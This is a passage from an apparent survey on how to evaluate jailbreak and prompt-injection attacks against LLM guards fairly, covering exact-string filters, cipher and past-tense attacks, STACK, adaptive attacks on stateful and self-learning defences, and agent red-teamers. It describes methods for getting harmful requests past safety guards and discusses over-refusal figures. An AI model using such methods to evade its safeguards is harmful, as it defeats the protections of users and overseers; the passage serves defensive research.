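### A filter that matches one exact string

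A defence built specifically for the new attack can easily look perfect but be worthless. Suppose an attack places a fixed 200-character passage before any harmful request and succeeds on 80% of requests. A developer adds a filter that blocks every message containing that exact passage, and the attack's success rate falls to zero. The filter causes no false refusals, because nobody types the passage by accident, and it uses almost no compute.

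By the usual measures this is an ideal defence. But if the attacker changes one comma, the success rate is 80% again.

Any attack with a fixed wording can be stopped perfectly by a defence that blocks only that wording. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect an attack paper to show that nothing can stop its published wording, and a defence that stops only that wording is no achievement. A useful comparison has to include variants that an attacker could easily make, and the defence's developer should not have seen them.

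*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a real filter of this type on prompt injections that make an assistant leak a secret. The first guard blocked any output that contained the secret exactly as written. When the planted text asked for the secret in a disguised form, such as backwards, GPT-4o leaked it in 56.7% of trials without the guard and 50.0% with it. A second guard undid the disguises its designers had thought of, and the leak rate for those fell to zero. For disguises kept out of its design, the leak rate was 33.3%, and one of them, a simple letter-substitution code, got through every time.

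The second guard is what a conscientious attack author might build in an afternoon. A paper evaluating this guard would report that the attack was easy to stop if it tested only the anticipated disguises, and that the defence had failed if it tested only the others.

### Two defences against the past-tense attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion built a defence against their own attack. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They also mixed in ordinary conversations, in varying proportions, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They measured false refusals on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless but borderline requests.

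| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could have made the defence they tested against as strong or as weak as they liked by changing a single setting. They could have made the attack look durable by reporting only the 2% mix, which leaves it working on a quarter of requests, or ignored false refusals and presented the 30% mix as a complete defence. Theyreported the results for every mix and concluded that defending against the attack is feasible, even though that conclusion does not promote their attack.

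The test has a milder form of the exact-string filter's weakness. The same language model, following the same instructions, reworded both the training and test requests, so the defended model faced new topics but not a different style of rewording.

A year later, other researchers built a defence for the same attack. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) compared a model's internal processing when the attack succeeds and when it fails, and identified the attention heads that matter only when it succeeds. They then learned scaling factors that weaken the harmful effect of those heads. They applied these factors while training the model to refuse past-tense requests, then removed the factors. This is meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the heads that the attack exploits.

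They tested ASGuard on four open models. They measured false refusals on a deliberately difficult set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Model | Attack success rate, before and after | False refusals on difficult prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42%, 8% | 28.9%, 66.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51%, 8% | 12.9%, 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38%, 19% | 70.5%, 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28%, 9% | 43.5%, 69.2% |

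The last column shows that false refusals on Qwen rose more than fivefold, which does not support Park and colleagues' description of the method as surgical and as minimising over-refusal. The test prompts are harder than most of what users send, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower, but it probably rose too.

ASGuard does compare well with some rivals. Ordinary fine-tuning with 30% refusals cut the attack's success rate on Qwen to zero, but the model then refused 98.5% of the difficult harmless prompts. Park and colleagues rightly call that model practically unusable. Yet on the combined score they use to rank defences, it gets 58.7, just behind ASGuard's first-place 58.8. The score therefore gives too little weight to false refusals, and an attack author who used it to choose a defence to test against might choose either one.

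Training against the past-tense attack also helped against others. On Llama, GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and the success rate of LogiBreak, a third jailbreak method, fell from 30% to 15%. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence generalises. It may, but the model had also become much more likely to refuse, and that alone would stop some attacks. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need to compare the model with another that refuses as many harmless prompts.

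### Three guards against a random cipher

Finding a ready-made defence to test against was even harder for Huang and colleagues. Their attack teaches the model a randomly generated cipher during the conversation and then sends the harmful request in that cipher. Each attempt can use a new cipher, so a filter cannot rely on a list of ciphers to block. In 2024 the attack succeeded on 86.3% of 320 standard harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to 20 attempts per request.

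No existing defence dealt with ciphers of this kind, so Huang and colleagues built their own. They put one guard before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another after it, and gave both the whole conversation and instructions to detect unsafe content. They tried three language models as the guard. Without any guard, the attack's success rate was 73.8% with six attempts per request.

| Guard | Attack success rate | Harmless requests flagged |
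|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

The Haiku guard stopped the attack by blocking almost everything. The Sonnet guard made no false refusals but tripled the cost of running the system, because each request took three calls to Sonnet instead of one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack is difficult to defend against.

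They had expected the outcome to depend on the guard's ability. If a guard is less capable than the model it protects, an attacker can choose a cipher that the model understands and the guard does not. Ball and colleagues later proved an extreme version of this, in which no fast filter can work for a purpose-built model. But giving the guard the same ability as the model barely helped here. Sonnet could read the cipher, because it answered questions in it. A guard that can decode a message may still not do so unless its instructions call for it.

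Huang and colleagues sent the harmless requests in the cipher too, so the Haiku guard's 96% false refusal rate is the share of harmless *enciphered* requests it blocked. Very few people teach a chatbot a random cipher before making a harmless request. If the guard left ordinary messages alone, a developer might accept it, and the attack would be close to beaten. If it also blocked many ordinary messages, it would be useless. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, so it doesn't settle whether the strongest of the three guards is a workable defence.

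Several other obvious defences remained untested:

- **Refusing the cipher lesson.** A guard could block any attempt to teach the model a new code, without trying to read the message. People who enjoy puzzles would lose a little.
- **Decoding first.** *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) suggests a hidden scratchpad in which a model decodes any cipher before deciding whether to answer, and refuses if it cannot. In this attack the conversation itself contains the key.
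- **Training on the attack.** Huang and colleagues gave their guards general instructions. Nobody trained a guard on conversations of this type.
- **Matching the lesson's wording.** The attack used the same ten teaching examples each time, and half of each example was in plain English. A simple filter could have recognised those sentences. The attacker would then have replaced them, so this is the exact-string filter again, but it shows how far the three guards were from covering the possibilities.

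*DecipherGuard* later tested a purpose-built defence on ten kinds of jailbreak and stopped 94%, compared with 29 to 58% for general-purpose guards. The encodings it names, such as Base64 and the Caesar cipher, are public and fixed, so the 94% may not carry over to random ciphers. Still, the gap shows that testing only general-purpose guards can greatly understate what a specialised one would achieve.

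None of this suggests that Huang and colleagues chose weak guards on purpose. They reported the false refusals and the cost, and these objections depend on those figures. But researchers who have spent months on an attack have little reason to spend months more on stopping it, and their paper is more striking if their attempts to stop it fail. People who design defences have a similar incentive to test them against weak attacks. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), which reviews 183 papers on defences against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), found that many relied on outdated attacks.

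### Rapid Response: producing the baseline mechanically

One remedy is to leave the attack's author fewer choices. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, were trying to help developers block new jailbreaks quickly after spotting them, but their method also produces a baseline for almost any attack:

1. Collect one or more successful examples of the attack.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 imitations of them, aimed at other harmful requests.
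3. Build a defence automatically from the examples, the imitations and a set of harmless messages.
4. Test it on fresh attacks of the same kind, on variants of the attack, and on harmless messages.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of doing the third step. In the first, a language model writes text patterns to block. The second fine-tunes a guard model on the examples and imitations. The third trains a small classifier, the fourth shows the guard similar past attacks before it decides, and the fifth adds a protective reminder to the user's prompt. The researchers used six attack methods against three models, each protected by the guard model Llama Guard 2.

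The fine-tuned guard did best. After one example of each attack, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on variants. The text patterns also cut success more than 15-fold on the original attacks, but they lost much more of their effect on variants, as expected of a method that resembles a more flexible exact-string filter.

Across the original methods and the variants, adding 1,000 imitations per method cut the average share of attacks that the fine-tuned guard let through from 12% to 1.3%.

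False refusals rose only slightly, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard's threshold to keep them level. The harmless messages for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that training on that collection probably explains some of the good result.

One of the six methods shows how little a test on an undefended model can reveal. It fills the prompt with many examples of a model complying, and in its ordinary form it never succeeded against Llama Guard 2. Peng and colleagues therefore had to strengthen it before they had an attack to defend against.

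Researchers who propose a new attack could use this method to report a result that others can compare, by giving the attack's success rate after the guard has learned from one, five and 25 examples. If the rate collapses after one example, the attack was new but easy to recognise. A rate that is still high after 25 means that either the attack varies in ways that a guard cannot easily learn or the procedure suits it badly. The procedure may be a poor fit for ciphers, because the model that wrote the imitations sometimes failed to encipher a request faithfully.

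The 93.6% figure is also limited evidence about future attacks. Peng and colleagues wrote the variants themselves, for instance by switching to Morse code from other codes, and did not design them to beat the new guard. They warn that attackers who know how the response works may find ways to exploit it. In that case, the value of the result depends on whether the attacker or the defender adapts last.

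Later work kept the approach but changed how a system notices new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags inputs that differ from what the guard has learned and then trains on them. It reports that Llama Guard stopped as little as 12% of some jailbreaks it had not trained on. With updates, AdaptiveGuard stopped all the test attacks after a median of two rounds, about twice as fast as Llama Guard with the same kind of updates. A baseline's score therefore depends on whether it has had a chance to learn from the attack.

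In *DARWIN* (2026), an attacking model keeps developing new jailbreaks and a guard trains on the results, so training doesn't have to wait for real attackers. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful content across nine benchmarks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercially deployed guard that works on live traffic. When someone confirms a new kind of jailbreak or a new category of harm, three software agents prepare an updated version of the guard.

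### STACK and the strong general system

An attack author can also test against a system that already stops every other attack. Companies have such systems, but outsiders cannot inspect them, and the companies can change them at any time. For example, earlier researchers reported that TAP, an attack in which one model searches for prompts that work on another, had a 94% success rate on an early release of GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues measured 34% on a later release, using a set of 50 requests, and they attribute the drop to stronger safety training. Comparing a new attack's success rate on the later release with the 94% reported for the earlier one would mean comparing results on two different models.

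Outsiders also can't see which part of a closed system stopped an attack. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, an input filter blocked 78% of plain harmful requests and 27% of past-tense ones. They could measure the filter from outside, but without access to it they could not retrain it on past-tense requests to see whether the gap closed.

For their paper *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), mostly from the research organisation FAR.AI, built an open system modelled on Anthropic's. One guard checks prompts to the open model Qwen3-14B, and another checks its answers. They first compared several guards using three existing attacks, adjusting the guards to the same false refusal rate so that none could score better simply by refusing more. The best guard was Gemma 2, a general language model given a few labelled examples. With it in place, the existing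 attacks had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their new attack, also called STACK, only after that. It succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests when the attacker could tell which part of the system had blocked a failed attempt. They computed another version on a different system, then checked which candidates carried over best to the target's separate parts. That version succeeded on 33%.

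The best existing attack, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, did better than STACK on the undefended model but scored zero on the defended one, where STACK did better. A paper that tested only the undefended model would therefore have ranked STACK below the existing attack.

This is a much better baseline than one that the author assembles after the attack and never tests against any other. Readers can see that the system stops other attacks, so its failure against STACK is informative. The 15% false refusal rate also favoured the defence, since McKenzie and colleagues consider it far too high for most real services.

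In other ways the system was weaker than it could have been. Both guards were smaller than the model they protected, because McKenzie and colleagues expect most companies to use smaller guards to save time and money. The guards judged prompts and answers separately, while Anthropic's newer guard reads them together. The 71% comes from the most successful of the four versions of the attack that the team ran in full, so a typical version would score lower.

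McKenzie and colleagues also report finding weaknesses in the deployed systems around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking each system's parts separately, which suggests the problem was not limited to their own guards. The 71% figure applies only to the open system, though, and Anthropic has since replaced the guards it used at the time.

### From "beats our baseline" to "hard to defend against"

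An attack author who has beaten a baseline often goes on to say that the attack is hard to defend against. This is a claim about all the defences a developer could reasonably use, including ones nobody has built. Let C be the set of defences with acceptable false refusals and running costs, let B be a baseline in that set, and let s(A, D) be the success rate of attack A, with its easy variants, against defence D. Then

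lowest s(A, D) over all D in C ≤ s(A, B).

If s(A, B) is low, the attack is easy to stop, because B stops it, but a high s(A, B) doesn't establish that the attack is hard to stop, because another defence could lower the value, possibly to zero. Similarly, a defence that stops the few attacks it was tested on may still fail against others.

A high success rate on the day of publication is mainly evidence that nobody had prepared for the attack, and it can fall sharply once defenders respond. The past-tense attack succeeded on 74% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but fine-tuning on 394 examples cut that to 24% and raised false refusals by three percentage points. The attacks in *Rapid Response* all got past a guard model, but one example of each was enough to stop nearly all of them.

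Better evidence comes from people who know the attack, want to stop it and try several different approaches. By that standard, Huang and colleagues tried one approach with three language models, since all three guards worked in the same way. Their result makes it less likely that a general instruction to look for unsafe content would be enough, but it is little evidence about guards trained for ciphers. The 71% for STACK comes from guards that had not learned from the attack, so it cannot show how well guards that had learned from it would do.

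Researchers often don't need to show that a new attack is hard to defend against. If a company or a paper claims that a system is robust, one successful attack refutes the claim, even if the developer can easily fix the problem afterwards. *do not write jailbreak papers*, an essay on ICLR Blogposts, recommends that new attacks target such systems. It argues that there is little value in showing that a small change to a known attack gets past a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. On that view, the best baseline is a system that someone has claimed is secure.

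An author who wants to argue that an attack is hard to stop can release enough material for other people to train a defence and test it on attacks left out of its training, taking care over who receives the material. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, few papers that introduce a jailbreak release a test set for it. Most claims that an attack is hard to stop therefore rest on whatever defence the attack's author had the time and inclination to build.

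## Who adapts last, and what each side may know

The side that adapts last in a test has an advantage. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for finished defences and broke most of them. *Rapid Response* trained a guard on finished attacks, most of which then failed. These results are compatible because an attack's success rate depends on which side adapts last, as well as on how good the attack and the defence are.

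### A game with three attacks and three defences

Suppose there are only three attacks and three defences, and both sides know how often each attack succeeds against each defence. The figures are invented:

| Defence | A1 | A2 | A3 | Highest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| D2 | 70% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| D3 | 35% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Lowest in the column | 5% | 10% | 30% | |

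If the defender chooses first, the attacker sees the choice and picks the highest figure in that row. The defender should therefore choose D3, which limits the attacker to 40%. If the attacker chooses first, the defender picks the lowest figure in that column. The attacker's best choice is then A3, which succeeds 30% of the time whatever the defender does. D1 would look best on a benchmark that contained only A1, with an attack success rate of 5%, although A2 beats D1 60% of the time.

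Game theorists call the first result the minimax and the second the maximin. If s(A, D) is the success rate of attack A against defence D, then

minimax = min over D of [max over A of s(A, D)] = 40%

maximin = max over A of [min over D of s(A, D)] = 30%.

The maximin can never be higher than the minimax. For any attack A′ and any defence D′,

min over D of s(A′, D) ≤ s(A′, D′) ≤ max over A of s(A, D′),

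and this still holds when A′ is the attacker's best first move and D′ is the defender's. Moving last therefore never hurts, and in this example it is worth ten percentage points. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) proves a related result for image classifiers. If a defence keeps every attack below some rate when the attacker moves last, it also does so when the defender moves last, because the defender can simply leave it unchanged. The reverse is not true. D1 is an excellent reply to A1 and a poor defence to commit to in advance.

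The defender can get the attack success rate below 40% by choosing a defence at random for each message and keeping the choice secret. If a system uses D1 for 52% of messages and D2 for the rest, A1 and A2 each succeed about 36% of the time and A3 30%, even though D1 and D2 each have a worst case of at least 60% when used alone. But an attacker who can resend a message will soon reach the defence that the attack works best against, so the benefit depends on limiting the number of attempts.

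In practice, either side may move last. Attackers can study a released defence for as long as they like before attacking it, and they always have the last move against a model with public weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The defender can have the last move against a published attack, since a company that runs its own service can read about the attack and patch the system. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why this helps the defender so much. If an attack procedure does not depend on the defender's model, it always produces the same kind of input, and the defender can collect samples and train on them.

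*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, describes the defender's task when the attacker moves first as "easy, just train on the attacks". For language models, such training can also increase refusals of harmless requests. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the past-tense attack stopped the attack completely only in versions that also refused at least a fifth of borderline harmless requests. The overview also notes that white-box tests imply that the defender moved first, since nobody can have the weights of a model that does not exist yet. Many papers don't state the order, so readers have to infer it from details such as access to the weights.

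The order of moves also matters within a single conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a jailbreak as a series of turns in which the defender commits to a reply and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. A reply that steers the user towards a safer topic avoids harm in that turn, but it also keeps the conversation going and may leave the attacker better placed. A tester who scores each reply separately would miss this effect on later turns.

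### The regress and how to stop it

The two sides in the example could also take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. The defender starts with D1, and the attacker replies with A2, which succeeds 60% of the time. The defender switches to D2, which cuts the success rate to 10%. The attacker then switches to A1, which raises it to 70%, the defender returns to D1, which cuts it to 5%, and the cycle starts again. Researchers would report 5% or 10% if they stopped after a defender's move, and 60% or 70% if they stopped after an attacker's. The two sides never choose D3 or A3, the best choices for a side that has to move first.

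Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, ran a sequence like this on a classifier of handwritten digits. Their attack raised the classifier's error rate from 2.6% to between 45% and 98%, depending on how much it could change each pixel. Retraining on the altered pictures brought the error rate back to 1 or 2%, but it rose again when they recomputed the attack for the retrained classifier. They repeated this for 80 rounds and found that each attack or defence worked well against the move just before it, but not necessarily against earlier ones.

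The classifier from the last round had become moderately robust, even to the next attack. A classifier trained from the start to reduce its worst-case error did better, but it was less robust to a different class of attack. Hamm and Mehra conclude that researchers should report results for pairs of attack and defence, never for either alone.

No result is final, because either side can always ask for another round of adaptation. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that this works against defenders. People expect a defence to hold against every attack, while an attack has to succeed only once, so even a good defence looks temporary. Among 1,162 papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security, Zhang counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Some of the unequal treatment is justified, because one successful attack does refute a claim of robustness,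 but a claim that an attack is hard to stop needs equally strong evidence.

Testers can freeze the defence and give the attacker the last move. This matches the situation of a developer about to release a model, but it understates the security of a service whose staff would notice the attack and respond.

Another option is to fix the number of rounds. The benchmark by Jain and colleagues, in which one language model attacks another, allows 15. In six of the scenarios, they also gave the defender an extra move by adding one paragraph about the provenance of information to its instructions. Successful attacks fell from 110 out of 270 (41%) to 70 out of 270 (26%). Since such a small change can affect the result this much, it makes sense to publish the success rate after each move.

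A tester can also fix the attacker's budget. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, lets the attacker run the agent up to 200 times per task, stopping at the first success. A budget is easy to state and repeat, but nothing in the defence determines how large it should be, and withstanding 200 runs is weak evidence that a defence would withstand 200,000.

Under any of these rules, researchers should set a stopping point before they see the results. Otherwise they can keep going until their own side is ahead.

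### Knowledge of the defence

An attacker can move last and still know very little about the defence. The evolutionary search against MELON, for example, succeeded on 76% of tasks when the attacker didn't know the defence's design and on 95% when the attacker did. A test should therefore treat the attacker's knowledge and the order of moves as separate variables.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, varied only the attacker's knowledge. They took 100 harmful requests and disguised each in nine well-known ways. For every disguised request, they made the model begin its answer with each of the 100 most likely first tokens and sampled 100 continuations from each. This showed which first tokens tended to lead to harmful answers. Their defence uses such estimates to make the risky first tokens less likely.

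They then chose one of the nine attacks for each request in two ways. One method picked the attack that was most dangerous to the undefended model. The other picked the attack that was most dangerous after the defence had reacted. Fresh samples gave the risk that remained, which is roughly the probability of a harmful answer:

| Model | Attack chosen without regard to the defence | Attack chosen with the defence in view |
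|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.037 | 0.044 |

Both methods used the same nine attacks and the same observations, so the differences come from taking the defence into account. On Gemma 3, the attacks chosen this way were slightly weaker before the defence was switched on, at 0.91 compared with 0.97 for the other method. An attacker who ranked attacks on the undefended model would have skipped many of them.

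Knowledge made little difference on Qwen, probably because the defence could steer the answer towards a safe opening. Under the strongest attack on each request, about 40% of Qwen's likely openings led to harm at least half the time, compared with 93% of Gemma 3's. If all nine attacks leave little risk, it hardly matters which one leaves the most. Zhou and Wang present this as an association between the two figures, not a proven cause. The judge was also a Qwen 3.8 model, so it was grading its own answers.

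A tester who used only an uninformed attacker would have got a roughly correct result for Qwen and a badly wrong one for Gemma 3. The tester could not have told which result was wrong without also running an informed attacker.

Zhou and Wang also used their measurements of the defence to write new attacks. On Gemma 4, the risk from these attacks after the defence reacted was 0.397, almost the same as from the best single attack among the nine fixed ones (0.396). Choosing the best of the nine for each request had given a risk of 0.64. In this study, knowing the defence helped much more in choosing among old attacks than in writing new ones.

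The experiment is a limited model of a real attack. Zhou and Wang chose and scored the attacks on the same requests, though with separate samples, and each prompt required up to 10,000 generated answers. They describe the defence as a tool for measurement rather than deployment.

### Defences that change during the attack

Some defences keep learning while in service, so an attacker can know exactly how a defence works without knowing its current state. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies image classifiers that update themselves on each batch of pictures they receive. In its tests, the attacker knows the update rule but not the random numbers the defender draws afterwards.

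One such defence, DENT, had reportedly added more than 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack to classifiers that already had adversarial training. That test used AutoAttack, which assumes that the classifier stays fixed. The gain shrank to less than three points against an attack that Chen and colleagues designed to account for the classifier's updates. Retraining on each batch with fresh random numbers did help against every attack they tried, which fits the advantage of a secret random choice in the invented game.

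Their approach can also be applied to a defence that never stops changing. The tester freezes the updating rule, lets the model keep changing under that rule, and lets the attacker adapt to the rule last. The tester also has to say whether the attacker can see what the defence has stored and who decides the order of the inputs. DENT failed completely when the attacker could collect pictures and choose the order to send them in.

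*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence of this kind for AI agents. After each conversation, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system writes a rule based on the failure and stores it. In later conversations, the system adds the most relevant stored rules to the agent's instructions. The attacker therefore adapts last within each conversation, but the defender can adapt before the next one begins.

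Le and colleagues tested the defence with two automated attacks that rewrite their prompts after each reply. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the defence cut one attack's success rate from 98% to 17.8% and the other's from 50% to 7.8%. The best of four existing defences cut them to 79.7% and 35.2%. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 were harder to attack even without the defence, which cut success rates on those models from between 16 and 30% to between 7 and 11%.

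To measure the effect of continued learning, Le and colleagues ran one of the attacks on GLM 5.2 with no defence, with a defence that stopped learning after 100 requests, and with one that kept learning. Over the whole series of requests, the attack succeeded 23.4%, 13.4% and 9.4% of the time, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the defence learned in the first 100 requests.

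The defence started each test with an empty memory, and many of the successful attacks came early, before it had any rules to apply. The overall success rate therefore depends on the length of the test, and a tester could lower it just by adding more requests at the end. Reporting how the rate changes over the course of the test would be more informative.

The same attack method also ran throughout, so the later results only show how the defence performs against a method it has already seen. Le and colleagues accept that the defence may do worse against attacks that differ substantially from those it has seen. A tester could measure this by switching to another family of attack halfway through and recording how far the attack success rate rises and how quickly it falls again.

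The defence can also learn from the judge's mistakes. Some legitimate tasks include a step that looks harmful on its own, and the judge marked these tasks as failures. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent's score fell from 66.9% with no stored rules to 64.7% with a frozen set of rules learned from attacks, and to 63.1% when it kept learning from the harmless tasks themselves. Le and colleagues mention that attackers can plant false experiences to corrupt agents that learn from experience, so a full test would include an attacker who tries this.

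### Defences that group similar queries

Many attacks send hundreds or thousands of similar messages, and a guard that checks each message separately cannot detect the pattern. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a defence that can detect it by grouping messages from all users by similarity of content. When a group reaches a certain size, a second guard checks a sample of it and may block the group, along with any later message that falls into it.

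Sabolić and colleagues tried two automated attacks, PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, on 35 harmful requests. The only feedback Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses from each attempt is whether the guard blocked it.

| Defence and attack | Boundary Point Jailbreaking | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message guard, unmodified attack | 77% | 80% |
| Grouping added, unmodified attack | 0% | 9% |
| Grouping added, attack adapted to it | 97 to 100% | 100% |

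The adapted attacks did better against the grouping defence than the unmodified ones had against the simple guard. For one of the adapted attacks, the attacker knew the defender's exact settings in the main tests. That attack still succeeded on at least 89% of requests when the attacker used a different model of how the defence measures similarity, so keeping such details secret would have given little protection.

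These figures count an attack as successful whenever the guard lets a harmful request through. Nobody checked whether a model would have answered the request, so the figures are not comparable with success rates that count harmful answers. Sabolić and colleagues built both guards from general-purpose models with written instructions, and guards trained for the task might do better. They also say that a defence that links messages differently may not have the same weaknesses.

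To test a defence that remembers earlier prompts, the tester has to send the attack's whole search, including the failures, without resetting the defence between prompts. Resetting it would measure only the single-message guard. The search also has to be long enough for the attack to converge. Sabolić and colleagues allowed 9,600 queries per request for PAIR and 250,000 for the other attack, which needs more.

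They found another weakness that an attack success rate would not record. Even with no attack in progress, grouping blocked 3.5% of ordinary messages, ten times as many as the single-message guard. An attacker trying to get ordinary users blocked raised this rate by 5.2 percentage points with only 250 messages, 0.1% of all traffic. Testers normally measure false refusals when there is no attack, but if a defence reacts to the messages it receives, they also need to measure the rate during one.

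### Who should play the attacker

The people who build a defence are usually the first to attack it. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) attacked their own defence thoroughly and reported that it failed. They wanted to stop language models from helping with just one task, making a bomb. Their guard was a language model that read the whole conversation and worked through a checklist, and they improved its instructions as they found weaknesses.

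Wang and colleagues invited the public to try to beat the guard. Six of more than 3,000 attempts worked, and the team used them to refine the guard. They also ran thousands of automated attacks adapted to the guard, graded the most suspicious results by hand, and found no real failures among them. Then they replayed 321 old jailbreaks from public collections, and one of these beat the guard every time.

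A developer who moves on to adaptive attacks should therefore still run the old fixed ones. The comparison with five other guards also resembles the invented game. The new guard was the only one to fail on the old jailbreaks, which the other five handled well, but it was also the only one to withstand a hand-written attack aimed at the guards themselves. A tester who ran only one of these attacks would have ranked the new guard either last or first, depending on which they chose.

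People graded all the answers, so no program served as both the defence and the grader. The models are now old, but it is still hard to find the weaknesses in one's own work.

More recent defence papers show how much a comparison depends on the developers' choices. *RATION* includes adaptive attacks on its own defence but none designed for the rival defences, and acknowledges that this may underestimate how vulnerable the rivals are. This favours the rivals and leaves the true size of any gap between them and the new defence unknown.

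*APEX* (2026) proposes another defence for agents. Its developers tried an additional adaptive attack on one benchmark but left it out of the reported tests because it did little better than the original attacks. A result like that can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. *APEX* acknowledges that stronger attacks are needed to tell which, but its developers chose to stop there.

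An independent team has more reason than the developers to keep attacking a defence. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield succeeded on nearly half of the requests, although its developers had reported an attack success rate of zero. But outsiders also have an incentive to succeed, since a successful attack makes a better paper, and Zhang complains that researchers often test attacks under conditions that make the threat look worse than it is. An independent team therefore needs the same stated limits on access and budget as the developers.

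An AI agent costs little and can attack every defence under identical conditions. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents were good enough to do this. It included 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 tidier versions written as exercises for students. The agent received a defence's code and had to alter 1,000 pictures so that the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

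An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. (The text gives the number of real defences broken as six out of 51, while a figure caption gives nine.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%). Attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

Most of the failures came from trouble with the defences' code rather than from the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the real defences. In 20 cases it could not get the code running in a usable form, and in nine more it could not make the code suitable for computing gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Such problems would also have slowed an expert, but they are poor evidence of whether an agent can see why a defence is weak.

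These models are now several generations old, and coding is one of the skills agents have improved at most. In 2026, agents have beaten the best automated searches in several settings. The algorithms agents wrote for *Claudini* succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. The agents had developed those algorithms on other models and an unrelated task.

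In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a research agent looked for weaknesses in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running on several models. The attacks it found were then frozen and tried once on each new case. They succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest search method. Part of that lead could have come from a better attacker model. When both methods used the same attacker model, the research agent won in two of three scenarios and tied with the best search method in the other.

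Agents still rely heavily on what people have already worked out. When the *Claudini* agents started with only GCG and internet access, instead of a library of 33 earlier attacks, their algorithms were far worse. Both 2026 studies also gave the agent a score to improve over many attempts. *AutoAdvExBench* instead tested whether an agent could use the code of an unfamiliar defence to work out why the usual attack fails on it. Neither 2026 study measures that skill directly.

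For now, the strongest test would combine both kinds of attacker. An agent with a fixed budget can attack every defence in a comparison in the same way, and independent people can then look for flaws in a defence's logic that the agent missed.

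## Setting up a fair comparison between an attack and a defence

An agent with a fixed budget can attack several defences on equal terms only if the tester has decided what the budget limits. Attackers use calls to the target model, computation, money and hours of work, and an attack that uses little of one may use a lot of another.

### Counting calls to the target

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give every attack the same number of target calls, B. One answer from the model under attack is one call. Refusals, blocked requests and practice runs all count, and a batch of ten answers counts as ten calls. The success rate is the ASR at N from earlier, with the same number of calls for every attack:

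ASR@B = (requests that yield a harmful answer within the first B calls) ÷ (all requests).

He and colleagues used this measure to test 11 attacks on 200 harmful requests, with up to 100 calls for each request. Two of the attacks changed places on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Calls allowed per request | TAP (another model searches for prompts) | Best-of-N (random changes to the request) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
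| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

A paper that allowed five calls would report TAP as the stronger attack, while one that allowed 100 would report Best-of-N. TAP leads by 34 requests at five calls and Best-of-N leads by only nine at 100, so TAP's lead is the firmer result. The order also depends on the target. With 100 calls, TAP led by 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o, while Best-of-N led by 71.0% to 22.5% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

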